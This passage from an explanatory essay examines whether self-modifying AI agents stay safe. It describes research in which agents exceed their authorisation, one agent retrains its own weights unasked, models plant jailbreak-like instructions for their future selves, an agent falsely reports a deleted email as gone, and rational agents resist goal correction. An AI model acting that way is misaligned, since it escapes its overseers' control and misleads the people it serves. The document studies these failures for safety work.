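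The argument also weakens the case for relying on human sign-off. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that whoever approves the design of a more capable successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. A reviewer can ask what an agent is trying to achieve and how it chooses its actions, but can't check each action in advance.

Not every surprise is of this kind. Steinberger could have worked out each step of the voice-message episode himself, but had not thought about it. Arbital notes that a system less capable than a person can still be unpredictable if it searches options people rarely consider. An operator who is often surprised may just be paying too little attention.

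Language models may also be harder to predict than Deep Blue, whose programmers chose its goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of neural networks specify how a model learns but not what it learns. An operator may therefore be unsure of the outcome as well as the model's individual actions.

But unpredictability alone is not dangerous. Deep Blue could do no harm with a brilliant move, because it could only play chess. According to Arbital, people can fully anticipate a superior player in a very simple game, such as noughts and crosses, if the player cannot act outside the game. Engineers use least privilege to limit an agent's actions in a similar way. People who trust ordinary controls think engineers can make these limits firm enough, while Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a sufficiently capable agent would find a gap the engineers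 missed. How soon this matters depends on the task, since an agent may plan better than its operator in mathematics but be worse at office politics.

### Where self-modification begins

Both groups of critics can also object that a ban has no clear boundary. An agent that remembers a fact and acts differently because of it has changed its own behaviour. Under a strict definition, that is self-modification, so the ban would prevent an agent from learning its user's name.

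Three changes by an imaginary office assistant can test which self-modifications an operator might forbid. First, it saves a note that its user prefers short emails. Second, it writes and keeps a script that merges spreadsheets. Third, it edits the rule that requires approval for payments above €100, raising the limit to €1,000.

| What the operator forbids | Saved preference | New script | Edited approval rule |
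|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting changes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Changes people can't read | Allowed | Allowed if a reviewer can follow it | Allowed |
| Changes that widen permissions | Allowed | Allowed unless it opens new access | Forbidden |

A ban on lasting changes forbids saving the preference for short emails as strictly as raising the payment limit. It also doesn't cover temporary changes that do permanent damage. The assistant could raise the limit, pay a fraudulent invoice and restore the old limit before the task ended. If a task runs for several weeks, even a temporary change can affect a lot of work.

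Readability is a poor guide to danger. Anyone can understand the change from €100 to €1,000, which is the most worrying of the three. A ban on unreadable changes would mainly rule out retraining the model. Requiring changes to be readable makes sense as a condition for review, but it doesn't identify which changes need approval.

A ban on wider permissions gives the most sensible results in the table. Its weakness is that the same change can be made in more than one place. Suppose the user complains about being asked to approve small invoices, and the assistant saves a note that she "prefers not to be asked about routine payments". The note resembles the preference for short emails but has the same effect as the edited approval rule, so an operator who guarded the rules and ignored the memory would miss it.

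Scripts raise a different problem. When the pay-report agent wrote its mail program, the office server already accepted mail from any machine. The program gave the agent no new authorisation and, strictly speaking, no new access. It let the agent routinely use an opening that nobody had noticed. To catch this, an operator has to ask whether a change lets the agent reach something, or act without asking, in a way the operator did not expect. That question covers all three cases, but answering it requires judgement, and the agent proposing the change should not be the one to answer it.

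### How supporters of a ban reply

Supporters can answer the boundary problem by defining the ban in terms of which files the agent may not change. The operator blocks the agent's account from writing to the files that shape its later behaviour, and treats any unapproved difference in them as a violation. This forbids some harmless changes, but a computer can enforce it without interpreting them.

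An operator could also limit memory without removing it, by letting the assistant save only values from a fixed set, such as short, medium or long emails, instead of free-form notes. The assistant could then remember the user's preference but could not record a new exception to the payment rule. It would also forget anything those values didn't cover, so this suits an office tool better than a personal companion.

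Drexler's argument is a reason to reword the ban, which supporters can accept. They can forbid unapproved changes from any source, including a second agent, and still let developers release tested versions. This keeps the fixed releases he describes.

Supporters of a ban can also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about least privilege while doubting that every operator will apply it perfectly. An agent that can't modify itself may still find an opening the operator overlooked, but it can't save the method for reuse. This helps when the harm comes from repetition, as with small unauthorised payments, but does little when a single use is enough, as with a leaked salary file.

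Yudkowsky's argument is harder to answer, because freezing a very capable agent does not make its plans predictable. Supporters of a ban can reply that letting the agent change would make matters worse, since someone would have to approve a series of successors without knowing what any of them would do. Anyone who wants to limit capability also has a reason to restrict self-improvement, because an agent could pass its tests and then improve itself beyond the limit. An individual company can also decide whether its own agents may rewrite themselves, even though it can't decide how capable the world's AI models become.

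## Do agents that change themselves stay safe?

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, from modification. For example, an agent whose goal is to win chess games has a reason to keep that goal, because a version with a different goal would win fewer games. This is the best-known theory on the subject, and it conflicts with the expectation among supporters of a ban that agents that change themselves will become less safe, at least for changes to an agent's goals.

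Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. They include drives to avoid being harmed and to acquire resources, so he is not arguing that AI would be safe. But if he is right, an operator whose agent has good goals has less reason to fear that the agent will remove them. He also allows that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

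### Three agents and one change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this argument holds. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the goal or policy (the rule for picking actions) that the agent will use from then on. The agent can make any change at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, so a guarantee that holds in the model should also hold for agents with fewer ways to change themselves.

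Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and earns points for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command replaces the agent's goal with one that awards full marks whatever happens.

In an invented example, ten games remain and each win is worth 1 point. An agent that still cares about winning wins 60% of its games, so it expects 6 points. An agent that has replaced its goal wins only 10%, because it has no reason to play well. It would earn 1 point under the original goal, but it would score all 10 under its new goal.

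Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they value the future:

| Agent | Goal it uses to score later games | Player it expects in later games | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
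| Realistic | Its present goal | Its changed self | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent types the command because its future self will be delighted with every result. In the worst case, it might then care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent does not see that the command would make it play worse, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent both predicts that its changed self would lose most of its games and counts those losses as bad.

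For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here h is everything that has happened so far, π₁ is the agent's original policy, and πₜ is its policy at step t, after any changes. Q₁ is the value of an action, including its later consequences, judged by the original goal. The equation means that the changed agent's choices are exactly as good, by the original goal, as the original agent's would have been.

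In the proof, an agent that chooses optimally would lose expected value by picking a successor that chooses badly in any situation it might meet, so the successor must choose optimally too. The same reasoning applies to each later version. Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The newer proof also covers agents that make changes with no gain, such as swapping one policy for an equally good one.

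But "safe" here means faithful to the original goal, which may be the wrong one. Suppose the chess agent's owner wants beginners to enjoy playing it, and tries to install a goal under which it would win only two of the ten games. This change would lower its score by 4 points under its present goal, so a realistic agent will resist it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that a realistic agent may switch off its own learning or exploration if either lowers its expected score. An operator who wants to stay able to correct an agent therefore can't rely on goal preservation, because it works against the operator's changes as well as the agent's.

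The proof also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its goal but tampers with the evidence, for instance by making the chess program report wins that never happened. The coding agent that deleted its checker's markers did something similar.

### Why the proof may not cover language-model agents

The theorem assumes that an agent has a definite goal, foresees how each change will affect its behaviour, and picks the best option. Agents built on language models may not meet any of these conditions. Their aims come partly from training and partly from instructions, memories and skills, so no single part of the agent contains a goal it could use to judge a change. An agent that saves a note about a satisfied customer is probably not calculating how the note will affect its decisions next month, and in this respect it resembles the ignorant agent more than the realistic one.

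Direct tests of whether language models protect their values give mixed results. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted new versions, tried them in test conversations, and then either adopted one or declared that it had finished. Across 54 runs, all six models kept writing about honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these values persisted even in a run that reached 101 versions.

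The models differed more in how often they declared themselves finished. Two Claude models did so in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11%. Stroganov measured what the prompts said rather than how the models behaved, and an agent could keep a sentence about honesty in its prompt through a hundred revisions while becoming less honest.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents received values such as openness or conservation, and some could revise these values as they worked. The gap between the best and worst average scores was three times as large when the values were fixed as when agents could revise them. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to protect assigned goals. However, the agents may have treated the values as a means of scoring well, and a rational agent has no reason to keep a means that isn't working.

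*SurvAIval* (2026) tests the related prediction that agents will protect themselves. It compares pairs of scenarios that differ only in who stands to lose from a decision. In two comparisons, agents showed more self-preservation when they stood to lose, as Omohundro would expect. But they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, so some of what looks like self-preservation may be a general reluctance to let things be shut down or lost.

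### Four routes to a less safe agent

Operators care more about whether an agent still refuses harmful requests and respects its limits than about whether it still has its original goal. In September 2025, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents stay safe in this sense after changes to their model, memory, tools or workflow.

To study changes to the model, researchers compared systems before and after training on tasks the systems had generated themselves. Every model that trained on its own data, including Absolute-Zero, became less safe. In tests run every ten steps over 200 steps of training, safety declined gradually. The researchers also studied SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising whatever it recently got wrong. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

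In the memory experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing real software faults and noting which strategies worked. Its weights did not change. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without these notes. Adding the notes cut its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests it completed from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes came from ordinary programming work, so a gate that checks only performance, such as the two-gate rule, could easily have let them through.

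In another memory test, the researchers gave seven models records of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback each action had received. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None of the models did so without the records. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths, because that approach had worked well before.

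The researchers had written those records by hand, so this test shows how models respond to misleading memories, not how often they form them. But an agent did form one in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, and an operator who checked it then would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply.

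To test the tools that agents save, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might unpack a harmless archive file and save a program for doing so, then receive an archive that might contain a path designed to reach system files. Across eight models, agents handled the risky task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The researchers did not compare them with agents that write a new program each time, which might make the same mistakes, so the test shows that saved tools are often insecure but not that saving them made the agents less safe.

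The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the projects, but it refused 69.0% when instructed to check whether each one was safe. Much of the problem was apparently that the agent had not checked, which is easier to fix than an inability to recognise malicious code.

A program called AFlow searched for the workflow, or arrangement of steps, that scored best on ordinary coding tasks. The workflow it selected generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step in this seemingly harmless workflow favoured detailed answers, so when given a request for malware, it could choose a working program over a mock-up that only printed messages.

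The table shows how SE-Agent and AFlow responded to harmful coding requests, and how much safety the researchers recovered by adding a safety instruction.

| | Before the change | After the change | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent, harmful completions | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow system, requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
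| AFlow system, harmful completions | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

SE-Agent was told to treat its memories as references and decide independently. The AFlow system was told to pay attention to safety when combining answers. Both instructions helped, but neither fully restored the agent's original level of safety.

Newer models have replaced all the main ones in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents, and it is more useful to ask whether later studies found the same pattern.

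### Whether harmless experience is enough

SE-Agent may have become less careful because its prompt was longer, since extra text can distract a model regardless of its content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. All seven models complied with more of these requests than before gathering experience. The researchers then replaced the experience with padding that kept the instructions the same length.

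| Harmful web requests completed | Before | With experience | With padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

Padding had almost no effect, so the content of the experience must have mattered. Zhao and colleagues explain that records of completed tasks give an agent examples of how to proceed but none of when to stop. Retrieving more records at once made GPT-4o less safe, even though each record was harmless.

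Part of the increase reflects greater competence. Some records mainly corrected the format of an agent's commands, which let it complete harmful tasks that formatting errors had blocked. Depending on the model, this explained up to 17% of the newly unsafe cases on websites and 18% to 39% of those in the household. The harm is just as real, but these agents had not become less cautious. They had already been attempting harmful tasks and failing, so any improvement in their skills would have revealed the problem.

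Agents can also become less safe when breaking the rules brings high rewards. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports experiments in which agents in this situation began by following the rules but drifted away from them. In groups of agents, the bad behaviour spread by imitation. Operators have some control over this, because they often decide what an agent is rewarded for.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that occur without an attacker in three newer models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They built a personal assistant for a fictional user, with 89 files covering areas such as email, calendars, health and finances. The agent first received everyday tasks that encouraged speed, completeness or consistency, and it could change its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response. It then received tasks in which its new habits might do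 harm. For instance, an agent that had learned to collect every detail for a medical appointment might reveal too much when replying to an employer.

Across every version of the safety tests that the researchers tried, self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%), while matching agents that could not change failed 833 (24%). That gap is far too large to be chance. However, the researchers were searching for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the changed one would fail, so neither figure predicts how often an assistant would fail in normal use. For the same reason, the results on one set of 720 tests, where the self-modifying agents failed 316 and the unchanged ones failed none, greatly exaggerate the difference.

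In the same results, change sometimes seems to have helped. The changed agent failed 514 test versions that the unchanged agent did not, but the unchanged agent failed another 242 that the changed agent did not. Some of those 242 are probably luck, since agents vary from run to run. Still, freezing agents would have kept whatever faults the changes removed. The changed agents were also more useful, completing 47% of the selected tasks compared with 36% for the unchanged agents.

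Changes to tools and skills did the most damage. Agents that made them failed 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to. Such faults are hard to notice from an agent's reasoning, which can be harmless even when the agent goes on to run a faulty program. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs, while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from instructions and memory, but only 55% of the harm from tools.

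### How a skill carries harm into later work

Those results show that tools and skills are risky, but not how a bad one stays in use. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed skills from the tasks that produced them to the tasks that reused them. In their example, a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when a programmer works on a project. The user wants the hook to send the project's local settings, which often include passwords, to another server, and asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the project's standard hooks. The agent finds the saved skill, follows it and again installs a hook that sends out the settings.

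For this to happen, the agent has to pass through three steps, which the researchers measured separately:

1. **Authoring.** The agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill.
2. **Retrieval.** A later task leads the agent to load that skill.
3. **Execution.** The agent follows the skill and causes harm.

An unsafe skill does nothing until a task retrieves it, so an operator could not tell from a single count of harmful results which step to fix. An agent can also learn an unsafe skill without a malicious user. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check during one job, then saves the workaround as a general repair skill.

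Mao and colleagues wrote 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. The first 18 tasks alternated between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three related but harmless ones, and the agent updated its skills after each group. The researchers then deleted everything except the skills and started a new session with the last three tasks, which were harmless. They had already checked that an agent without the skills did these tasks safely, so any new harm had to come through the skills.

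They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, each with five methods for turning experience into skills. They also tested Hermes with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. With the EvoSkill method, every agent caused harm in 25% to 31% of the new session's tasks. The SkillOpt method wrote unsafe and very general skills on OpenClaw, but the agent never retrieved them, so they did no harm.

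Learning skills helped agents complete more harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it also made them complete more malicious ones in 17. An operator who chose a method by its success rate on harmless tasks could easily pick a dangerous one.

An attacker supplied nine of the 21 tasks in each episode, far more than most agents are likely to encounter. When Mao and colleagues replaced those tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The study is therefore good evidence that agents retain bad lessons, but much weaker evidence that they develop such lessons on their own.

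However, in two combinations examined more closely, even three malicious tasks raised harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. The starting figure is well above the 1.5% average, so these two combinations might have been unsafe even without the attacker.

All four agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the 21 combinations are not independent confirmations. A model that refused more malicious requests would have left the agents fewer bad examples to save.

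Models did most of the judging, as in the study by Shao and colleagues. Mao's team checked the models' judgments by having three people label 450 task records without knowing which method had produced them. One model judge agreed with the human majority on 93.6% of the records, about as often as two people agreed with each other. By its labels, 14 combinations caused harm in the new session instead of 15, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

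### SafeEvolve

Mao and colleagues also built SafeEvolve, a safeguard that works both when an agent writes a skill and when it looks for one to use.

When an agent in SafeEvolve proposes a skill, a critic reads it together with its history, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks the unsafe passages. Another component deletes those passages or narrows rules that are too broad, but it can't add text. If the edited skill still loads and has a lower risk score, it replaces the original. Otherwise, the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached, so SafeEvolve can admit a skill that its critic has flagged as risky.

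When a later task needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. If the task ends in harm, SafeEvolve records a mark against every skill the agent retrieved, and it retires any skill with too many marks. This catches some skills that looked safe at first, but only after they have contributed to harm.

The researchers tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two of the skill-writing methods. It reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, and the share of tasks in which agents retrieved an unsafe skill from 35.3% to 8.7%. Agents also completed fewer tasks, mainly in the new session, because some repairs had removed steps they still needed. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries a repaired skill on a few harmless tasks and keeps the repair only if the skill remains useful.

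| Safeguard | Harm in the new session | Tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| Usefulness checks only | 8.0% | 72.0% |

The last two rows make SafeEvolve look less impressive. SecureClaw, a separate security add-on that hardens OpenClaw with fixed rules, was practically as safe in this test, and its agents finished many more tasks. Each row covers 150 task runs, so SafeEvolve's 4.0% means six harmful results and SecureClaw's 4.7% means seven.

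The version with only usefulness checks used the same mechanisms as SafeEvolve but received no information about safety. It still removed more than half of the harm, and its agents completed the most tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the skill library tidy, whatever the reason for discarding a skill.

None of these safeguards reduced the original misuse much. Agents completed 66.0% of the malicious tasks with SafeEvolve and 70.4% without it. SafeEvolve mostly prevented one user's bad request from affecting the next user.

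### Agents that ended up safe

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that repeated self-modification can end safely. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that decide whether an agent may act, for instance by checking that a user's permission is still valid. Many of the rewrites were meant to make the programs run more efficiently. Every starting program was correct. The researchers recorded what each program did and counted refusing permitted work as an error, so a program could not pass by blocking everything.

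A typical saving was to store the result of a permission check instead of repeating the check. This is safe as long as the program detects when the permission changes. The researchers then added a rule under which permission could disappear at a higher level without changing the program's local record. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, 22 acted without permission under the new rule, although all had passed the earlier tests. The original programs, which checked permission every time, remained correct.

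This supports freezing agents, but it depends on which program the operator freezes. The starting programs survived because they were cautious. A frozen program that already used the shortcut would have failed in the same way.

The outcome after the failure depended on how the system chose which version to run. Zhang and colleagues used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system to manage archives of programs. When the system relied on old test scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, even though each of those 22 archives contained a correct one. When the researchers repeated the tests under the new rule and updated the scores, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed those tests, but three of those programs still acted without permission in new combinations of events.

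Another failure came from the common default of keeping the current program when every proposed replacement fails its tests, even if the current program has just failed too. In the 14 cases where this happened in one comparison, going back to the starting program always restored safety, and keeping the current one never did.

In the main study, two policies ended with fully correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing. One policy tested every new version in full. The other went back to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or paused if none did. An operator could copy either policy, but a program that ends up correct may have acted without permission along the way, and permission rules are unusually easy to test. Nobody can write a complete test for whether a personal assistant has told an employer too much.

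Evidence of this kind is rare. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found that most of the work concerns how unsafe material enters an agent and how to contain it. It found little on whether anyone can repair everything an agent has derived from a bad memory or skill, or whether the agent stays safe once it starts adapting again. This is partly because one harmful run is enough to show that an attack works, but to show that an agent has recovered, researchers must check every later situation in which the bad influence could return.

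Another, more pessimistic survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), divides agents into five parts and the process of change into five stages. The researchers judged that 17 of the 25 resulting combinations face critical threats with no effective defence. These are their own ratings, and they concern deliberate attacks, so they do not show how an agent would fare with ordinary users.

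There is even less evidence that agents become safer by changing themselves. When the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied also stored records of refusing harmful tasks, their safety still declined, though by less, and they refused more harmless requests. The programs in the permission experiments started out fully correct, so they had no room to improve.

The surveys also exclude many systems a cautious operator would run. Lin and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if it decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, likewise requires the agent to run without human intervention once it starts. An agent that only drafts changes for a person to approve meets neither definition. The poor record of unsupervised agents is therefore a reason to check their changes,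 but it does not show that checked changes go wrong as often.

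## Do agents extend their own reach without being told to?

In most experiments on misevolution, researchers set the agents up to change themselves by supplying a skill library or a training loop. Those experiments show what happens to an agent once it changes, but not whether it would start changing itself, or seek access nobody gave it, during ordinary work. Operators need to know that even if they have never switched on a self-improvement feature.

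### A repair that replaced the model

The clearest case of unrequested self-modification comes from *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026. The company's researchers used two copies of one open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download and alter, in the same system. One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. Both copies loaded from the same stored weights, so replacing those weights would change the agent as well as the application.

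The model had not been trained on kelp, and the application initially scored 0% on the test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the application's code, and it could deploy a new model.

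The agent traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it and replaced the old version. From then on, the application and every new session of the coding agent ran on the retrained model.

A human engineer might have done the same, since training is a standard way to teach a model something it doesn't know. An engineer could also have changed only the software around the model, for instance by adding a guide to kelp to the application's instructions. Irregular found that the choice depended strongly on the agent's capabilities and surroundings. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the update than at proposing it.

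That last limit may not hold for long. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion parameters improved itself when researchers asked it to edit its own weights, while smaller models failed. Because the researchers asked for the edits, the result doesn't show that a model would make them unprompted. But an agent that already proposes retraining would need only this ability to carry it out.

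Retraining also had effects beyond teaching the model about kelp. In one demonstration, the retrained model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the source. In another, the agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had previously learned. These changes affected every service on the shared model, and the people running the other services had no reason to suspect that a repair to the kelp application had changed theirs.

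It is harder to say whether the agent broke a rule, because it had been given the training tools and had not been told to leave the weights alone. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. Steinberger's critics and defenders disagreed about his OpenAI key for much the same reason. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary request can lead an agent to modify itself. But the researchers built a system in which retraining was possible and useful, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in companies.

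A less clear-cut case comes from OpenAI. When a long task reaches the limit of how much text a model can consider at once, some systems have the model write a summary and continue from it in a fresh context. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into these summaries that could carry over into the next context. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to drop its restrictions. At least one of the unauthorised instructions changed behaviour.

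This is only partly self-modification, because a summary of this kind normally disappears when the task ends.

### What the user did and did not authorise

To count how often agents overstep, researchers first have to establish what each user authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, do this with an "authorization contract" for every task:

A = (I, C, O)

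I is the user's instruction. C lists the completion criteria, and an agent completes the task if it meets any one of them. O lists unauthorized actions, and an agent oversteps if it performs any of them.

In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile. The agent may consult a programmers' forum, but the user has not authorised it to post there from the user's account. In one run, the agent published some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. It met a completion criterion but also performed an action on the forbidden list, and a test that checked only the fix would have given it full marks.

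The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping, from sources such as news reports, online forums and earlier research. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks, which they call AuthorizationBench. Agents attempt the tasks in a sandbox with imitation services. The researchers deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible and checked that the agent could finish without it. A second model plays the user, replying only when the agent contacts it and refusing anything outside the contract.

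Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort on three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. For some models, the rate varied with the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs on OpenAI's harness and 18.9% on Anthropic's.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they interpret the overall figure to mean that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. Every task is based on a case in which an agent did overstep, and each includes some pressure to do it again. In 118 of the tasks, that pressure is a malicious text from an outsider. Everyday work probably involves less pressure to overstep.

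Other features of the test make the figure too low. The judge, another language model, checked only for the actions listed in the contract, so it missed any other overstepping. The runs were also limited to 35 turns, and longer jobs give agents more chances to go wrong. The judge seems reliable, since a person who labelled 100 runs agreed with it on 97.

How much work an agent finishes does not indicate whether it will stay in scope, although operators often choose agents on that basis. Across the 24 configurations, the share of tasks an agent completed did not correlate with the share in which it overstepped. GLM 5.3, for example, completed about 95% of its tasks and overstepped more often than any other model.

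One clean trial run is not a much better guide. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. Agents finished the task within scope in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so in all three runs in only 63.6% of cases.

### Pressure, reasoning and asking first

Zhang and colleagues then compared runs that differed in one respect at a time.

| Runs compared | Share in which the agent overstepped |
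|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Malicious text from an outsider | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would cause no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not consult the user before finishing | 21.6% |

Higher reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate because its effect differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Operators therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make an agent more obedient.

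In 87 pairs of closely matched tasks, all four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under malicious pressure. In the malicious version, planted text contains a command to take the forbidden action or a forged approval from the user. In the ordinary version, the user's request may be vague, an old instruction may have expired, the permitted route may take more steps than a shortcut, or a person without authority may tell the agent that going further would be reasonable.

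A likely reason is that developers train models to resist commands from strangers, whereas an inconvenient procedure looks like part of the job. The malicious texts were also fairly simple, so a skilled attacker might succeed more often. Still, an operator who protects an agent only against attackers leaves it unprotected in the conditions where these agents did worst.

The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping could be due to chance. That is worrying because it suggests that agents don't limit their overstepping to unimportant boundaries. More than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm, so a safety test that counts only damage would have missed those cases.

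Agents that consulted the user before finishing had 40% lower odds of overstepping, after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. The link may not be causal, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. They may have asked mostly when the boundary was easy to notice, and they might have respected those boundaries without asking.

The agent also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs (68%) where it both contacted the user and overstepped, it made contact only after it had first overstepped. The agent on the forum, for example, would have mentioned the post only after the code was public. Real people may also tire of a stream of approval prompts and approve actions outside the contract, which the imitation user never did.

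### Agents with real accounts and real targets

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents far more freedom than AuthorizationBench allows. Each agent had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and access to email and a chat server. It could run any command and edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

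The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and ran destructive commands. In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and suggested resetting its whole email client as a "nuclear" option. It did so after the researcher approved twice. According to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, Ash reported the problem solved, but the email was still in the inbox on the provider's server.

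Ash asked before acting, which AuthorizationBench would count in its favour, but the person it asked had no right to approve. Ash also ended up with less reach, because it had cut off its own access to the mailbox.

The participants were trying to cause failures, so the study doesn't measure how common failures are. Shapira and colleagues learned more about the agents' initiative by watching them between attacks. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every half hour to work through a task list that the agent can write itself. The agents could also schedule jobs for later and rewrite their own instructions. The researchers were surprised that the agents hardly ever used the task list or scheduled jobs on their own initiative. Instead, they mostly waited and asked their owners for detailed instructions. Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously.

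They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and stronger models now exist. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set newer agents a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents went outside the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

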